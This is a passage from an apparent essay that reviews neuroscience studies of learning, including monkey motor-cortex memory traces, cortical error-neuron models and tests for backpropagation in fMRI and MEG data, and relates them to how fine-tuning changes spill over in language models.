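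The brain may favour familiar patterns because they take little effort to use, but Feulner and Clopath's model suggests another explanation, that the brain can't easily work out how to use other patterns. If so, a learner with an imperfect error signal should depend more on existing representations than one with exact backpropagation. Brain-like fine-tuning of a language model might then be more likely to use an existing persona. But it could also use existing medical features, and the monkey experiments don't show which it would use.

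### Changed activity, unchanged behaviour

Learning a new task can also change how the brain performs an old one without changing how well it is performed. In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had three monkeys use a familiar cursor mapping, learn a new one and then return to the familiar one. After a short period of readjustment, the monkeys controlled the cursor about as well as before, but with different neural activity.

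The difference was specific to the lesson. The team calculated how the activity from the final stage would have moved the cursor under the new mapping. That activity would have moved the cursor towards the target more effectively than the activity from before the lesson, although this did not help the monkeys while they were using the familiar mapping.

This is possible because many patterns of activity produce the same movement. Each mapping turns ten numbers into two, horizontal and vertical velocity. Producing the required velocities under both mappings therefore fixes at most four of the ten dimensions, leaving at least six in which to store a new lesson without disturbing an old one.

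Losey and colleagues found that learning a new task clearly changed the neural activity behind another task, but mostly in directions that didn't influence behaviour. Like the long weight changes from evolution strategies, this result shows that internal changes can be a misleading measure of spillover.

Memory traces don't reveal how the brain learns either, because simulated networks that learn the same sequence of mappings by gradient descent also develop them, with no special mechanism for protecting old skills. The traces shrink when the networks receive a strong cue indicating which mapping is in use.

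### What rule does the brain use?

Predictive coding is one proposed explanation of how each synapse could get the right error signal. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) propose another in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*.

Their model has two populations of neurons in each area of the cortex. One represents what the network perceives or predicts, and the other carries errors. Errors travel between areas through their own connections, and nearby error neurons then determine how each representation neuron changes. A connection's update depends on the firing rate of the sending neuron and a voltage difference within the receiving neuron, so the rule is local. Learning runs continuously, without separate forward and backward phases.

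The model's dynamics approximate backpropagation, and the approximation improves as the error neurons' direct influence on the activity of the representation neurons weakens. Experiments have found neurons in many parts of the cortex that respond to mismatches between expected and actual events, which makes the proposal plausible, but they have yet to distinguish it from rival theories. If the brain did learn this way, its influence kernel would be close to that of gradient descent, and we would expect similar spillover from the same representations.

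In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backpropagation in brain recordings. They calculated the activations and gradients that each image produced in eight vision models, then tested how well these predicted the brain activity of people looking at the same images. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) from eight people showed where the activity occurred, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) from four people showed when.

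The gradients predicted some brain activity that the activations did not, mainly in higher visual areas and more than half a second after the image appeared. But in the team's main model, gradients from all the layers matched brain activity best at the same moment. If the brain used standard backpropagation, sending errors back through the visual system layer by layer, gradients from the deepest layers should have matched first and those from earlier layers later. Gradients from deep layers also tended to match early visual areas rather than the higher areas that would be expected.

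Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn their representations by fundamentally different mechanisms, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The participants were looking at pictures rather than learning a task, and the gradients came from the models' training objectives, which may not resemble the brain's.

The results also don't rule out every form of backpropagation. Max and colleagues' model has no separate backward phase, so its errors don't have to arrive in a later wave. In one version, higher areas predict the image and the errors start in early visual cortex. This version might explain why gradients from the deep layers, which are closest to a model's error, matched early visual areas. Nobody has yet tested this explanation against the recordings.

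Measuring the connections between neurons could show more directly whether learning with familiar patterns requires smaller synaptic changes than learning with new ones. Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning*, describe experiments that track these connections while an animal learns to use a brain-computer interface. They say that the precise rules for synaptic change in motor cortex are still unknown, and propose a three-factor rule that approximates gradient ascent on the reward. In such a rule, the change in a synapse typically depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins and on a third signal, such as reward.
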